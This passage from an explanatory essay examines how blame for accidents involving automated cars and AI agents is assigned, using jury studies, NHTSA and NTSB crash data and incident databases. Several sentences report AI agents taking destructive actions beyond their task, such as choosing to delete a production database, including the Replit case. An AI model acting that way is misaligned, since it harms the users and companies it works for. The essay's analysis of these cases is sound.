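The method makes a large difference. Suppose a juror assigns 30% of the blame to the AI, 40% to the company, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. If the juror redistributes the AI's share among the other three in proportion, the company gets 57%, the user 29% and the victim 14%. The user's share has risen by nine points but is still half the company's. Whether that counts as blame shifting to the user depends on whether the company should have absorbed all 30 points.

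Nguyen and colleagues suggest an exception for people or companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could collect the full compensation from any one of them, whatever percentage of the blame that party bears. This would protect a victim when the jury puts too much blame on a user who has no money, but a user could also have to pay the company's share.

A shift of a few percentage points in blame can decide whether someone is compensated where the law has a cut-off, as in Florida, which bars compensation for people mostly at fault for their own injuries. Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about such rules and showed them a live calculation of the compensation, but participants rarely moved a party across the threshold. They also describe an observational comparison of real juries by Best and Donohue, which found fewer verdicts assigning the victim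 more than 50% of the fault in places with a 51% cut-off. Some juries may be trying to soften the rule, although the places could differ in other ways.

With AI agents, blame may depend on who chose the harmful method. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes cases in which one party tells another to make money, and the second decides to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whoever did the hacking, whether person or AI. An engineer who asked for a small repair would therefore benefit from a log showing that the agent chose to delete the database.

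The agent's wording may also affect who gets blamed. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies in which people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. Joo also warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. An agent's message that it "panicked", like the one in the Replit case, could encourage people to see it as having a humanlike mind and draw attention away from whoever gave it access to a live database.

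### What crash reports count

Experiments show how people judge invented accidents. Researchers use collections of reports to find out how often operators or machines are at fault in real ones. The largest US collection for automated cars comes from a June 2021 NHTSA order that requires car makers and companies that run automated vehicles to report certain crashes on public roads.

This collection includes a crash if driver assistance or an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. That window is much longer than the five seconds Tesla uses in its own statistics. It captures crashes in which the system gave up control just before impact, but also those in which the driver had switched it off well beforehand. At 62 mph, a car travels about 830 metres in 30 seconds. A report in this collection therefore doesn't establish that the system was driving at impact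 or that it caused the crash.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. A tow alone no longer makes a driver assistance crash reportable, and companies have to report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if the property damage exceeds $1,000. Totals before and after the change are not comparable, because a fall could reflect the new rules instead of safer cars.

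Comparing companies is just as risky. In the first ten months or so, they reported 392 driver assistance crashes, of which 273 involved Teslas. Tesla had many cars with these features on the road, and those cars automatically sent it crash data. A company whose cars don't do this may learn of a crash only when a customer complains, so some of its crashes may go unreported. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted the figures for the number of vehicles or the distance they travelled.

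The most useful part of a crash report is often the written account of what happened. For years, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold these accounts and the software version from the public as confidential business information. Outsiders could see that a Tesla had hit a stationary object and how fast it was going, but not whether the car had warned the driver. The public data also has no entry for whether the driver was watching the road, so anyone trying to divide the blame would be missing evidence about both the car and the driver.

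Even a published account comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

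California has separately required companies testing automated vehicles to report any collision that causes injury or property damage within ten days, including whether the car was in autonomous mode. The state publishes these accounts, which makes them more useful to outsiders than Tesla's federal reports. But the companies write the accounts themselves, and the recorded mode can be misleading if someone takes over at the last second.

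According to the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, Uber's records included 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, but that total reveals little by itself.

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| The test car hit something | 2 |
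| A pedestrian vandalised the stationary test car | 2 |

A critic could cite the 37 incidents involving self-driving cars in 18 months, and Uber could reply that another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, but neither count shows whether the software drove well. The 25 drivers who hit a test car from behind may have been following too closely, or the car may have braked unexpectedly. The second explanation is plausible because Uber worried enough about false alarms to build a delay into its emergency braking. Deciding between the two would require the log for each incident.

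The two crashes in which the test car hit something are also hard to classify. In one, it struck a bent post that stuck out into its lane. In the other, an oncoming vehicle entered its lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. A coder could attribute that crash to the operator, who was steering, or to the driver of the oncoming vehicle. Under NHTSA's 30-second rule, it would count as an automated vehicle crash, although the operator may have prevented a much worse one.

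The total also lacks a matching denominator, so it can't be converted into a rate. Uber's fleet had driven the route of the Tempe crash about 50,000 times, but the 37 incidents came from its whole test programme.

### Who decides what caused an incident

Safety investigators have the best evidence, and they usually find causes on both sides. The table summarises the NTSB's findings on four crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

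| Crash | People in the finding | Autopilot's role in the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 | Truck driver failed to give way; car driver was inattentive | Design contributed by letting the driver disengage |
| Culver City, California, 2018 | Car driver was inattentive and misused the system | Design was part of the probable cause |
| Mountain View, California, 2018 | Car driver was distracted, probably by a phone game | Steering the car off course was part of the probable cause |
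| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019 | Truck driver failed to give way; car driver was inattentive | Design and lack of limits on use contributed |

All four findings include the car driver's inattention and criticism of Autopilot. The board's findings on the two Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024 likewise covered the drivers' behaviour and Ford's design. These reports offer little support for the idea that careful investigators overlook the machine. But someone who reduces each crash to a single cause could list most of them as driver error. The same is true of Tempe, where the operator's inattention was the probable cause and Uber's failures were only contributing factors.

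The board investigates few crashes and chooses them for their severity or for what might be learned from them, so its findings can't show how often Autopilot or the drivers using it fail in general.

NHTSA staff reviewed 956 crashes in their investigation of Autopilot, which closed in April 2024. They set aside 489 for reasons including missing data, another vehicle being at fault and Autopilot not being in use. They classed 211 of the remaining 467 as crashes where the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

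NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak checks on attention had allowed drivers to expect too much of it, although the group of 211 crashes could easily be reported as the fault of careless drivers. The crashes were evidence of both a failure by the driver and a foreseeable flaw in the design. A coder may record one or both, depending on the question the coder is trying to answer.

Press reports contain much less evidence. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* used software to collect and code news stories published between January 2015 and August 2025, and compared crashes involving partly automated cars with those involving other motor vehicles.

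| Contributing factor | Partly automated cars | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted driving | 28.7% | 9.8% |
| Speeding | 24.0% | 13.1% |
| Dangerous or improper but legal driving | 20.2% | 15.7% |
| Fatigue | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Illegal lane change | 9.7% | 8.2% |

Distraction was almost three times as common in the reports on partly automated cars. Automation may well make drivers less attentive, but differences in how evidence is collected could also explain the result. A car that logs hands-off warnings or tracks the driver's eyes can provide evidence of distraction that an older car can't. Reporters and police may also be more likely to ask whether the driver was watching when a car was partly driving itself.

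About 80% of the crashes involving partly automated cars had only one recorded factor. If a driver looks away and the car fails to brake, a full account needs to list at least two factors. A short news story often mentions only the cause the police announced first, and software that codes the story can't add what the reporter left out.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection covering all kinds of AI systems, also relies mainly on news. Its editors group the articles about each event under one entry. The entry for Tempe includes the azcentral story, which drew on a police report of more than 300 pages and appeared more than a year before the NTSB's findings. The story begins with the streamed television show, then reports that Vasquez looked down 204 times in the last 11.8 miles. It also quotes an Uber spokesperson, who said the company trains its operators to stay attentive and react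 when the system fails.

Someone who coded the crash from that story alone would probably blame the operator. But the database's standard fields list the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed, not the person who supervised the system, so a count based on those fields would make nearly every incident look like a company's failure.

Incidents involving AI agents are even harder to count. Someone classifying the Kiro outage would call it a user error if they relied on Amazon's statement and a system failure if they relied on the employees who spoke to the Financial Times. The public knows about the Replit and PocketOS incidents because customers described them. A company has little reason to tell anyone when its agent deletes the company's files, so the known cases overrepresent failures that angered a customer or were leaked.

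### The accidents that operators prevented

The most important gap in all these collections is that they leave out most of the occasions when an operator stepped in successfully.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by the system | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mistakes the operators corrected | 990 | 90 |
| Crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Share of mistakes the operators corrected | 99% | 90% |

A crash database would contain ten reports from each fleet, and all twenty would record that the operator failed to step in. The fleets would look identical, although Fleet A has a much worse system and much better operators. Blaming human error for all of Fleet A's crashes would be especially unfair, since its operators prevented 99% of the crashes its system would otherwise have caused.

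California tried to record some of these events through its reports on disengagements, the times when a test driver took over or the system gave up control. But test drivers also take over when there is no danger, and companies had some discretion over which events to report. A company could also report fewer disengagements by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in.

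The collections are still useful for finding failures that recur, such as cars on Autopilot hitting stationary emergency vehicles. That pattern led NHTSA to open its investigation, and such a pattern can also show that a developer had reason to know about a problem. But the collections can't show how much of the blame operators deserve, or whether they usually get more than that. To test whether operators get too much blame, researchers could give two groups of coders the same set of crashes, one with only the video and police report and the other with the action log and warning history too. If the first group blamed the operator much more often, the missing records would be the likely reason.
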